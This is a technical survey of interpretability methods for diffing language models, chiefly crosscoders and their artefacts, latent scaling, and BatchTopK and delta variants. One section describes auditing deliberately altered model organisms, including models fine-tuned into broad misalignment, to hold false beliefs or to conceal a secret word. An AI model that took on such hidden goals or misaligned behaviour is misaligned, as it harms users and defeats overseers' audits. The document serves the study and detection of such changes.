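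Returning to per-layer transcoders makes paths longer and easier to break, but the loss in output accuracy may be small. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave an image classifier very similar accuracy when they replaced its MLPs, and that both did badly when they replaced all layers for all image patches.

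Lange and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each latent writes only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would need about 400 sets of decoder weights instead of 3,240. Shortcuts could still form within a window, but not across the whole network. They think penalising each layer's decoder direction separately is more promising, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4 instead of 2. They hadn't tested this, and a commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. If that result holds up, the reduced penalty on extra directions is not the main cause of the uneven spread.

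For now, a higher replacement score is a good reason to prefer a CLT for finding which parts of a prompt and which broad concepts influenced an output, but not to trust the number or order of the steps in the graph. A researcher who wants to know whether a model worked something out or recalled it should start with per-layer transcoders, because they at least have to represent what each layer adds. With either dictionary, the researcher should then remove the proposed intermediate step from the original model and see whether the later steps fail. None of these studies ran that test on both dictionaries for the same model and prompts, so they don't show that either is more faithful in general.

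## Latents wrongly assigned to the chat model

A researcher can credit a latent to the wrong model even when its label is accurate and it has a real effect on the output. This is a particular risk with crosscoders, because the two models share each latent's activation and only the decoder directions differ. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) measured how often this happens with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original training penalty, about two thirds of the latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model were also clearly present in the base model. A crosscoder that enforced sparsity differently made almost no such errors, although both crosscoders captured the difference between the models' outputs equally well.

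### What the relative decoder norm measures

The *relative decoder norm* compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder directions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{chat}\rVert-\lVert d^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{chat}\rVert,\lVert d^{base}\rVert)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, 1 if the base direction has length zero, and 0 if the chat direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* if it scores at least 0.9, *base-only* if it scores at most 0.1, and *shared* if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, since a base length of 0.2 and a chat length of 1 give ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.9.

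These cut-offs apply only to this formula. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses each model's share of the total decoder length, which would give the same latent a score of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

The score also ignores the angle between a latent's two directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two models with different architectures, found many latents that counted as shared even though the two directions were almost at right angles. The problem is milder between a base model and its chat version. In the two crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, 90% and 61% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. Anyone who claims that a latent means the same thing in both models should still check the directions as well as the lengths.

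A latent at the chat-only end of the scale has a base decoder direction of length zero, which can be mistaken for proof that the base model lacks the feature. Early results cast doubt on such latents. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of theirs, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that latents exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things and to fire often. Minder and colleagues traced much of the problem to the L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. This penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

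### Complete shrinkage

The first artefact, *complete shrinkage*, can occur when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose a latent fires at 1 wherever a concept is present, the concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the base direction has length $b$ and the chat direction has length $c$, the loss on each of these tokens is

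$$(0.4-b)^2 + b \;+\; (1-c)^2 + c$$

For the base model, the loss is lowest at a length of 0, where it is 0.16. A length of 0.1 gives 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. For the chat model, the best length is 0.5. Training would therefore end with lengths of 0 and 0.5 and a relative decoder norm of 1. The latent would look exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 40% of the strength. The base model's 0.4 would remain in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

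The base direction shrinks to zero because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. If the penalty were instead the length of both directions joined into one vector, a base direction of length 0.1 would raise it only from 0.5 to √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51 while lowering the squared error by 0.07, so training would keep a short base direction.

### Latent decoupling

In the second artefact, *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other latents. For example, a shared latent that fires at 3 and has a direction of length 1 in each model has an L1 penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that both fire at 3 with length 1 would produce the same two reconstructions with the same total penalty, 3 + 3 = 6.

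A tie in the loss doesn't explain why training would choose the pair. But the pair can save space in the dictionary when the two models use a concept on partly different tokens. An ideal crosscoder would then have three latents: one for tokens where both models use the concept, one for tokens where only the chat model does, and one for tokens where only the base model does. Two latents, one for each model, can do the same job. With activations and lengths of 1, the two arrangements compare as follows:

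| Tokens where the concept is active | Three latents: number active | Three latents: L1 penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In the chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is equal in every row, so the two-latent arrangement frees a place in the dictionary without increasing the penalty. But the three-latent arrangement uses one fewer active latent on tokens where both models use the concept, so it does better when measured by the number of active latents.

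In the crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions. Some pairs fired strongly on many of the same tokens, where one shared latent would have been enough. About 60% fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired together. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference between them but not a new concept. Pairs this close account for only a small fraction of the chat-only latents, so where decoupling affects the others, the base model's version is probably spread over several latents.

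### Latent scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents are false, Minder and colleagues needed a test that does not rely on the base direction the crosscoder learned. Their method, *latent scaling*, measures how well the latent's chat direction explains each model's activations. Let $f_i$ be the latent's activation on token $i$, $d$ its chat direction, and $y_i$ the activation vector of the model they are testing. They look for the number $\beta$ that minimises

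$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i\rVert^2 = \beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i) \;+\; \sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2}$$

They calculate $\beta$ once for each model and divide:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{base}}{\beta^{chat}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along the latent's direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is about equally present in both models.

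For example, suppose a latent has a chat direction of length 1 and fires at 1 on one token and 2 on another. Along that direction, the chat model's activations measure 1 and 2, and the base model's measure 0.9 and 1.8. Then

$$\beta^{chat}=\frac{1\times1+2\times2}{1^2+2^2}=1,\qquad \beta^{base}=\frac{1\times0.9+2\times1.8}{1^2+2^2}=0.9$$

The ratio is 0.9, so the concept is 90% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. If the crosscoder still learned a base direction of length zero for the latent, the latent's relative decoder norm would be 1 and a researcher would call it chat-only.

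Minder and colleagues use the ratio instead of $\beta^{base}$ alone because features overlap in superposition. If another feature of the base model lies partly along $d$ and tends to occur on the same tokens, $\beta^{base}$ would be above zero even for a concept the base model lacks.

The ratio combines how strong a concept is with how often it occurs. If a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ equals that strength times the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength every time the latent fires, or at full strength half the time.

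### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

The ratio shows that a latent is falsely chat-only, but it doesn't show whether shrinkage or decoupling is to blame. The two artefacts leave the concept in different places. After complete shrinkage, it stays in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After decoupling, other latents have put it into the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with two other targets:

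- For the *error ratio*, the target is each model's activation minus what all the other latents contribute. They leave out the tested latent's own contribution so that an important latent shows up in the target.
- For the *reconstruction ratio*, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation.

In the worked example, suppose that no other latent writes along $d$ in the chat model, so $\beta^{chat}$ is 1 for both targets. The base model's 0.9 and 1.8 could end up in several places:

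| The base model's 0.9 and 1.8 | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in the error | 0.9 | 0 | Complete shrinkage |
| Entirely reconstructed by other latents | 0 | 0.9 | Latent decoupling |
| One third in the error, two thirds reconstructed | 0.3 | 0.6 | Both |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. None of the three latents in the table qualifies. These limits are conventions, and the second is fairly loose. A latent with ratios of 0.15 and 0.45 would pass both tests, although in this simple setting the base model would have the concept at 60% of its strength in the chat model. Minder and colleagues partly address this by comparing the crosscoders at many thresholds. They also check that shared latents have high ratios, and that adding a latent with low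 ratios to the base model's reconstruction improves that reconstruction little.

### Why BatchTopK should make fewer errors

The second crosscoder uses BatchTopK, which ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the summed lengths of their two decoder directions and keeps only the highest. A longer decoder direction for the base model raises the loss under the L1 penalty, but under BatchTopK it makes the latent more likely to be selected, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero.

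Decoupling also becomes less efficient. Only a limited number of latents can be active on each token, and a chat-only and base-only pair takes up two of those places, while a shared latent takes up one. Using the shared latent usually gives a better reconstruction because it leaves the second place free for another latent.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, expect that other designs that directly limit the number of active latents, such as TopK and JumpReLU, would work about as well, but they did not test this.

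### The two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both crosscoders on layer 13 of the two 26-layer models, using web text and chat logs. Each has 73,728 latents, and they chose the settings so that about 100 are active per token. Sorting the latents by relative decoder norm gave very different counts:

| Category | Relative decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
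| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Latent scaling shows that the L1 crosscoder is less reliable than the BatchTopK crosscoder at identifying what chat training added, even though it found far more chat-only latents. Of its 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, compared with only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134. The L1 crosscoder's three clear groups were therefore largely a product of the training loss. Lindsey and colleagues saw similar groups in Claude 3 Sonnet, but nobody has published latent scaling results for those latents, so the share that were wrongly assigned is unknown.

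Ranking latents by relative decoder norm can put the wrong one first, as two latents from the L1 crosscoder show. One fires on sensitive questions that call for a balanced answer, such as "What do you think about war?", but not on the same question about flowers. Its norm is 0.964, but it fails the test for chat-specific latents because its reconstruction ratio is 0.59. The other fires when the model needs to reinterpret a user's request. Its norm of 0.903 barely qualifies it as chat-only, but it passes the test easily, with an error ratio of 0.05 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.30.

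The norm is a much better guide in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. But the cut-off of 0.9 appears too strict there. Minder and colleagues count 301 BatchTopK latents with both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 latents reach the cut-off, so at least 167 good candidates fall outside the chat-only category. The L1 crosscoder has more latents in that category, but only 13 with ratios that low.

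The same pattern appeared in four other model pairs. In the table below, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: latents only in the fine-tuned model | False | BatchTopK: latents only in the fine-tuned model | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
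| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The last two rows are weak evidence for BatchTopK, because it made no false assignments only by making no assignments at all. In the medical pair, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, so the norm cut-off may again have excluded a few real differences. The reasoning pair had no such latents, which could mean that the extra training created hardly any new latents or that the crosscoder missed them.

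The same problem appears in an independently trained crosscoder. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released an L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models, with 16,384 latents, 265 of them chat-only. When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to it, the error ratios of its chat-only latents were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder, which suggests complete shrinkage. About 18% of the chat-only latents also had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents.

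### The patching test

Latent scaling measures whether a concept is present in the base model's activations, but not whether it matters to the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this separately by trying to turn base activations into chat activations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They run the base model on a conversation and take its activation at layer 13.
2. They add the contributions of a chosen set of latents, using each latent's chat direction.
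3. They feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. They compare the predicted next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model.

Minder and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The full gap is the divergence with the base activation alone. If adding a set of latents halves that divergence, the set closes 50% of the gap. The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. They also report results for tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, because the two models differ most at the start of an answer.

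The first test replaced the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the first nine tokens.

Next, they tested whether the relative decoder norm could identify the latents responsible. They took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They split each set into a top and a bottom half, ranked either by norm or by latent scaling, and patched in one half at a time.

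In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with higher norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher norms did the same as the other half or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned latents that matter to chat behaviour, but ranking by norm did not separate them from those wrongly assigned to the chat model.

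The patching test is partly a second test of whether a latent is present in the base model, because it adds the latent's full chat contribution to the base activation without first removing what the base model already has. In the worked example, patching would add 1 to the base model's 0.9 and give 1.9, while the chat model has 1. A falsely chat-only latent may therefore do badly because adding it overshoots the chat model's value, even if the concept matters to both models. The comparison of rankings still holds, since such a latent should rank low in a search for differences. But the 6% is not a clean measure of how much the lower-ranked latents contribute to the chat model's behaviour.

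### Why overall fidelity cannot choose between them

The two crosscoders close about the same amount of the output gap. That score depends on the sum of all the latents' contributions, and very different dictionaries can have the same sum. Replacing a shared latent with a chat-only and base-only pair leaves both reconstructions unchanged, so no measure of the combined output can detect the change, even though the pair wrongly implies that each model has a feature the other lacks.

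BatchTopK had slightly lower reconstruction error. On held-out text it explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model and 87.0% in the chat model, compared with 83.6% and 84.9% for the L1 crosscoder. Choosing by this score would have led to the better crosscoder here, but for an unrelated reason. The score does not reveal that two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are false, and a decoupled pair would not affect it either. Deciding which model a latent belongs to requires a test of each latent individually.

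### Labels for false and genuine latents

Minder and colleagues also scored automated labels for the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder. They used a harder form of the detection test, in which the snippets that don't activate a latent are close in meaning to those that do. They then grouped the latents by their combined rank on the error and reconstruction ratios.

In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the clearest signs of shrinkage and decoupling had much lower label scores than the rest, while in the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about equal regardless of how strong those signs were. The least affected latents had similar scores in both crosscoders. Latents wrongly assigned to the chat model may therefore explain much of why earlier researchers found chat-only latents hard to interpret.

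How often a latent fires may partly explain the link. In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and a latent that fires in many contexts is hard to describe in a sentence. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. A label can't settle whether a latent belongs to the chat model, though a poor one is a warning sign.

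Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have clear meanings. One fires on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but not on the same sentence with "Paris" in place of "Texas". Another fires when a user asks for the current gold price, which the model cannot look up, but not when the user asks what determines the price. Several relate to refusal. One of these fires on a question about building a bomb but not on three other sensitive prompts, while another fires on all four.

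To check that the refusal latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added two of them to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful requests, the response stated that the model could not give instructions and mentioned safety. With a latent for stereotypes, the response included a warning about harmful generalisations. Both responses then went on to discuss cheesemaking, so in this example the latents were enough to start a refusal but not to sustain it.

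About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, which mark where a user's or the model's turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler patch, using the chat model's own activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as patching in the more chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly closer. The simple patch doesn't replace the crosscoder, because it doesn't reveal what the template tokens contain. But much of the output gap can be closed without a dictionary, which is another reason not to judge a dictionary mainly by how much of the gap it closes.

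### What both crosscoders leave out

Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse patch, which keeps the base reconstruction and adds only the chat model's reconstruction error. For both designs, this closed slightly more of the gap over full answers than the crosscoder's latents did. Dumas and colleagues put both figures at about 60%. They can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear and either patch may be enough to restore the same prediction. Over the first nine tokens, the error closed much less of the gap than the latents did, so the crosscoders seem to capture how an answer starts better than how it continues.

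BatchTopK may also miss some latents that belong to one model. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-specific latent would reduce it by 1 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK would select the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. A change made by fine-tuning therefore has to be unusually important, or frequent, to get its own latent. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. That produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of chat-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead reserve part of the dictionary for shared features, so that the rest can specialise in features that belong to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this approach as a baseline.

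Latent scaling doesn't require a crosscoder, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Dumas and colleagues applied it to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model and found many more chat-specific latents than in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They also trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the output gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. Even a version of it with 2,304 latents closed 82%. An SAE on the difference uses all its capacity for what changed, whereas a crosscoder uses most of its latents for what stayed the same. These results make the crosscoder a questionable default for diffing a base and a chat model, though they come from one layer of one pair of models.

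### New concepts and old concepts in new places

A latent labeled "chat-specific" may represent a concept that the base model also has. Minder and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a concept that the chat model learned during fine-tuning from one that the base model already had but uses in different contexts. Latent scaling uses only the tokens on which the latent fires, so if the base model does not represent the concept on those tokens, the ratio is near zero, even if the concept is strongly present elsewhere.

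Suppose the base model represents refusal when it reads a story in which someone declines a request, and the chat model also represents it just before answering a harmful question. A crosscoder could learn one latent for the story and another for the question. The second latent would have a ratio near zero and pass every test described here. It would correctly show that the chat model represents refusal in a new situation, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that chat training had created the concept. The L1 crosscoder's pairs of latents with matching directions but different contexts suggest that such cases exist. Searching for the latent's direction in the base model's activations on other text could expose some of them.

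The evidence is also limited to middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues looked mainly at chat-only latents and did not examine whether base-only latents show what a model lost in fine-tuning, or how shared latents changed. If a crosscoder latent has low error and reconstruction ratios, a researcher can reasonably say that it marks something the chat model represents and the base model does not, on the tokens where it fires. To say that fine-tuning created the concept, the researcher would also have to show that the base model doesn't represent it anywhere else.

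## Model diffing after narrow fine-tuning and across architectures

Chat training changes a model enough that even a crosscoder biased towards shared latents finds some specific to the chat model. Differences are harder to find in two other comparisons. *Narrow fine-tuning*, for example on bad medical advice alone, changes activations only slightly and on few tokens. Models with different architectures learn separate activation spaces, so a researcher can't subtract one model's activations from the other's. Researchers have modified crosscoder training for both cases. The modified crosscoders find more differences, but their relative decoder norms are harder to interpret because the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors depend partly on the role the designer gave that latent.

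### A loss for the difference between two models

BatchTopK favours latents that lower both models' reconstruction errors, so a small change on rare tokens seldom gets a latent of its own. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss term for the change itself. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert (b-a)-(W_{ft}-W_{base})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\Big\rVert^2$$

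The zero replaces the activations of the latents designated shared, which make up 20% of the dictionary, and $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the rest. Shared latents still help reconstruct both models' activations, but they can't help predict the difference. Without this restriction, a shared latent that contributed 10 for the base model and 10.5 for the fine-tuned one would account for a difference of 0.5, and training would not encourage a separate latent for the change.

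The training text also makes differences between the two models more common. The researchers sampled 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and then ran both models on every text. Answers from the fine-tuned model are more likely to contain the behaviour that fine-tuning changed. These texts supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the mixture also includes the fine-tuning data if it is available, though an outside auditor may not have it. In two test cases, leaving that data out gave latents with similar effects.

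### Ten models with known changes

To test whether the crosscoder detects real changes, the researchers used ten *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known property. Two Llama models believe false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. A Gemma model hints at the word "gold" but must not say it. A Qwen model acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The other six are Llama and Qwen models that became misaligned more generally after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports.

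For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They read the texts on which each latent fired most strongly, then steered with it by adding its decoder direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that passed these checks. The comparison included two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents, and one that designates some latents as shared but has no difference loss.

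| Crosscoder | Models with a confirmed latent | Variance explained, extreme sports (Llama) | Variance explained, cake fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | 10 of 10 | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| Designated shared latents | 6 of 10 | 80.1% | 72.7% |
| BatchTopK, 200 active | 5 of 10 (4 by another count in the paper) | 79.3% | 69.5% |
| BatchTopK, 400 active | 4 of 10 | 81.6% | 77.7% |

The BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents had the highest or joint-highest explained variance in all eight models with published figures, yet it found the fewest changes. Choosing by explained variance would therefore have picked the least useful dictionary, although the comparison isn't at matched L0 because this crosscoder had more active latents. The share of dead latents, which have stopped firing, is no better a guide. On the cat model, 64% of the delta design's latents were dead, compared with 8%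 for BatchTopK with 200 active latents, and both found the change. Explained variance and the share of dead latents can reveal failed training, but not whether a dictionary has found what fine-tuning changed.

The score of ten out of ten depends on a fairly lenient standard. Steering with the cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk about animals in general. In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked of the three candidates changed behaviour, so the other two would normally count as false positives. The paper reports no "method-level false positives", but it uses that phrase for models on which a method found nothing, which are false negatives.

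Steering also doesn't show that a latent is specific to the fine-tuned model. Adding the directions for the false facts and for misaligned behaviour to the *base* model produced the same false claims and harmful advice. The researchers reasonably conclude that the base model was already capable of misaligned behaviour but didn't normally show it. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed when the model uses a direction without creating it.

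The decoder norms are consistent with this. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had 52.5% of its total decoder length in one model, so its decoder vector there was only about 11% longer than in the other. It would score about 0.55 on the scale that Minder and colleagues used for Gemma, and a researcher applying their cut-off of 0.9 would have classed it as shared and missed it.

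As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506. A score of 0.525 is well outside that range, so it is unlikely to come from training noise alone.

### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* covers the other hard case, models with different architectures. It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" plus "9" in another. The researchers therefore match the shortest spans of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models, and use the activation at the last token of each span. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked.

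In an ordinary crosscoder, latents for one model compete for active places with shared latents, which lower two errors at once. The *dedicated feature crosscoder* removes this competition from part of the dictionary. It reserves latents $z_A$ for model A and $z_B$ for model B, and leaves the rest, $z_S$, shared:

$$\hat a^{A}=W^{A}_{excl}\,z_A+W^{A}_{sh}\,z_S,\qquad \hat a^{B}=W^{B}_{excl}\,z_B+W^{B}_{sh}\,z_S$$

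The main experiments reserve 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model. A latent reserved for Llama reads only Llama's activations and writes only to Llama's reconstruction. Errors in reconstructing Qwen never change that latent, so it can specialise in something that only Llama represents.

However, a latent reserved for one model may represent a concept that both models have, because training can learn a shared concept twice, once in each reserved part. The researchers found such "mirror features" when they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Every latent reserved for Llama has a Qwen decoder direction of length zero, whether or not Qwen has the concept, so the relative decoder norm gives no information about these latents.

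The first test of the design used artificial activations, where the correct answer is known. The data contain 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belong to one model only, and a random linear transformation and shift give the second model different directions for the shared concepts. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, but it usually also labelled more shared or meaningless latents as exclusive. It also beat a crosscoder with designated shared latents, but this is weaker evidence because that crosscoder forces a shared latent to have the same direction in both models, and the shared concepts in these data have different directions.

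On Llama and Qwen, the dedicated and ordinary designs scored almost the same on the usual metrics. Both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their average detection scores were 87.78% and 87.77%. Telling them apart required a direct test of exclusivity.

### Translating a latent into the other model

The exclusivity test has to avoid the crosscoder's own account of which latents are shared. The researchers therefore built a separate translation between the models:

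1. They train a linear map with an offset that predicts one model's activations from the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to translate a latent's decoder direction into the other model.
3. They steer the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one, at increasing strengths.
4. A language model rates how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

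If steering makes Llama praise the United States and the translated direction does the same in Qwen, the rating is 5 and the exclusivity score is 1. If Qwen does something unrelated, the rating is 1 and the exclusivity score is 5. The researchers scored only latents that had a good label and a clear steering effect in the model they came from, since a latent that does nothing would otherwise look exclusive.

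The dedicated crosscoder's reserved latents got the top score more often than the ordinary crosscoder's latents. For the ordinary crosscoder, the researchers used the 500 latents with the most extreme decoder norms for each model, and many of those scored 1. This is good evidence that the dedicated design finds more exclusive latents, but a score of 5 is weaker evidence that a particular latent is exclusive. The linear map minimises average error, so it may translate rare directions badly, and the translated direction could then miss a concept that Qwen has. Scoring rare concepts that both models are known to have would show how often this happens.

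The method found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, a Llama latent for American exceptionalism, and a GPT-OSS latent that controls copyright refusals. The researchers hadn't expected the copyright latent, and such surprises are the main reason to search without a hypothesis. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same case, since written tests cover only risks someone has already thought of.

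Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, though, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening and following it with other tests. The results also varied across training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and some narrower latents about China in only two or three. Even the Communist Party latent is evidence only of a difference in representation, since Llama may contain accurate information about the Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

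### Cut-offs that do not carry over

Latents fall into three clear groups in comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, but not in every comparison. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares an ordinary "dense" model with a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its MLPs. The researchers trained both five-layer models from scratch on the same billion or so tokens. The decoder norms don't form separate groups for the mixture of experts, the dense model and both. The researchers set cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, which assigned 910 latents to the mixture of experts, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both.

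A latent just past 0.7 has a direction in the mixture of experts that is still 60% as long as its direction in the dense model. Other studies use stricter limits or a different formula, so their counts of exclusive latents mean different things:

| Study | Score | Cut-off | Shorter direction as a share of the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, base and chat | Difference divided by the longer length | 0.9 | 20% |
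| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, artificial data | Share of total length | 0.8 | 25% |
| *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* | Difference divided by the longer length | 0.7 | 60% |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Share of total length | None (takes the top three) | About 90% in the run with a score of 0.525 |

The finding that the dense model has more features of its own therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and could also depend on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are 1.7 times as large as the other's, a concept they share equally would have decoder vectors whose lengths differ by the same ratio. Its score would be about 0.71, just enough to count as exclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* rescales activations to balance the two models before training, which makes such errors less likely.

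Angles between decoder directions are even less informative here. The researchers took the nearly perpendicular directions of many shared latents as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. That inference relies on both models having the same coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do because one was trained from the other. Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so a concept may lie along (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other and still play the same role in both. Low cosine similarity is therefore expected between independently trained models, although it is a warning sign after fine-tuning.

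### Attribution among three models

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* extends attribution to three models at once: a small student model before training, the same student after training, and a stronger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher scores every token. The question is whether the student acquires new features from the teacher or learns to use the features it already has differently.

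In two of the study's three experiments, the teacher's activations have more coordinates than the student's, so the study adjusts for width. If latent $j$ has decoder direction $d_{mj}$ in model $m$, and that model's activations have $n_m$ coordinates, the *model attribution score* is

$$\mathrm{MAS}(m,j)=\frac{\lVert d_{mj}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'}\lVert d_{m'j}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_{m'}}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's coordinates. For a direction of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over $n$ coordinates, that sum is $\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives 1 at any width. Suppose the two students have 1,536 coordinates each, the teacher has 3,584, and all three use a latent equally. Each model's corrected score is then one third. Without the correction, the teacher's score would be 0.43.

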